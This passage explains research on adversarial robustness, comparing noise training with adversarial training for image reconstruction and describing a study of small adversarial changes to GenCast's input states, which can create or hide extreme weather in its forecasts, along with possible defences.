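For example, suppose the signal has a typical size of 1, the ordinary noise has a size of 0.5, and an attacker can add a change of up to 0.5. The best multiplier is 0.8 without an attacker and 0.6 with one. Training with extra noise of about 0.65 instead of an attack also gives 0.6. Reducing the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the typical worst-case error from 0.85 to 0.80 but raises the error without an attack from 0.45 to 0.50, so reconstruction also has a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

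The extra noise has to be larger than the attack, because most of it points in harmless directions. In the early classification experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues limited the noise to the same maximum size as the attack, which may be one reason the noise helped so little. Classifiers also have decision boundaries, which reconstruction methods lack, so results from one setting don't necessarily apply to the other.

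The equivalence can fail when a method has to amplify some measurements more than others, as in the two-number example. An attacker puts the whole change into the measurement that the method amplifies most, while random noise spreads over all of them. Noise training then reduces the sensitivity roughly as it should, but not optimally. In simulations of such linear problems, Krainovic and colleagues found that the resulting loss of robustness was usually small.

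They also trained U-Nets, a standard type of network for turning one image into another, on three tasks. For removing noise from photographs, noise training was as robust as adversarial training and more accurate on unattacked inputs. For sharpening blurred photographs and reconstructing knee scans from a quarter of the usual measurements, it was much more robust than ordinary training but less robust than adversarial training. On the noise-removal task, noise training took 3.0 GPU-hours, the same as ordinary training, while adversarial training with a three-step attack took 9.7.

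Noise training takes less computation than adversarial training, but it loses detail. When Krainovic and colleagues trained for larger attacks, it produced smoother images than adversarial training did, especially when the task was to sharpen blurred photographs. This loss may not show up in the squared error, because leaving out an uncertain detail often adds less error than putting it in the wrong place. They also tried penalising the slope of the network's output, which for small noise is nearly the same as training with noise. This gave less smooth images but took more computation.

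A developer also has to find the right noise level for each task and attack size. Unlike randomised smoothing, noise training runs the network only once on each input and provides no certificate. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems*, a theoretical paper from 2022, concludes that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when there is a lot of it, but often can't give highly accurate solutions when there is even a little.

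### Small errors in weather observations

A weather forecast also begins with a reconstruction. Satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations measure the atmosphere at scattered points, and software combines their readings with a recent short-term forecast to estimate conditions on a global grid. A forecasting model then predicts how those conditions will change.

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a learned model from Google that the three researchers considered the best available at the time. GenCast takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and produces the next one by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, then repeats this to forecast further ahead. The attack uses gradients to find small changes to the two input states that push a later forecast towards a chosen outcome.

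Imgrund and colleagues let the attack add noise of at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, the usual difference between a short-term forecast and the final estimate. They chose this limit to represent less than the average influence of one satellite out of about 100. They describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the limit applies to the amount of added noise, not the number of altered values.

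The individual changes may be larger than the 0.25% rise in total error. When errors are independent, their squares add, so an extra error 7% as large as the normal one raises the total by only 0.25%. Even changes of that size would be well within the usual uncertainty.

Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 populated places and random dates in 2022, and altered the observations two days before each target time. On average, a noise increase of about 0.08% was enough to turn the forecast for wind or temperature into an extreme one, meaning a deviation in the top 1% for that quantity. Rainfall needed less than 0.05%. At the full 0.25%, the attack raised the forecast by these amounts:

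| Quantity | Average increase in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Wind speed, averaged over 12 hours | 30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C |
| Rainfall over 12 hours | 221 millimetres |

The attack could also hide real events. In tests on past weather, it removed the rain that GenCast had correctly predicted for Cyclone Amphan in 2020 and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. It also erased the 2006 European heat wave, but less convincingly, because the altered forecast gave temperatures of only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

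Statistical checks would probably miss such changes. Even a test based on perfect knowledge of the normal error detected only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rainfall, when each attack was just strong enough to produce an extreme forecast.

A real attack would be harder than the researchers' experiment, which changed the finished grid. An attacker would have to alter the raw observations before the software combines them with other data. Forecasters also update their predictions regularly, so the attacker would have to keep altering new observations. The attack also relies on the model's weights, which are public for many leading weather models. Without them, an attacker who needed 1,000 trials at one forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

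The experiments don't show how much of the sensitivity is a fault of GenCast, because the real atmosphere also amplifies small differences. As with surrogates, finding out would require comparing the forecast with a trusted physical model run from the same altered state, which Imgrund and colleagues didn't do. A change of 24.6 °C within two days looks more like an error in the learned model than a plausible response of the atmosphere, but only such a comparison could confirm it.

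They didn't test any training-time defence either. They expect adversarial training to require too much computation for leading weather models, or to make them less accurate than traditional forecasts. Ordinary training runs GenCast's noise-removing network once per example. With their settings, one full attack on a two-day forecast runs it about 400 times and computes gradients through each run. Training could use a much shorter search, but with the usual risk that the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

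Training with random noise would avoid the search for adversarial examples. The evidence from image reconstruction makes it worth trying, but it suits weather forecasting less well than denoising, because some errors in the initial state grow much faster than others. Too much noise could also make the model smooth away the early signs of a storm. A useful test would measure both the accuracy of ordinary forecasts and how much the input must change to create or hide an extreme event in the forecast.

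For now, Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of learned weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data. Checking extreme forecasts against a traditional model could expose some invented storms, but it would miss attacks that hide a real storm, because those forecasts wouldn't look extreme enough to check.
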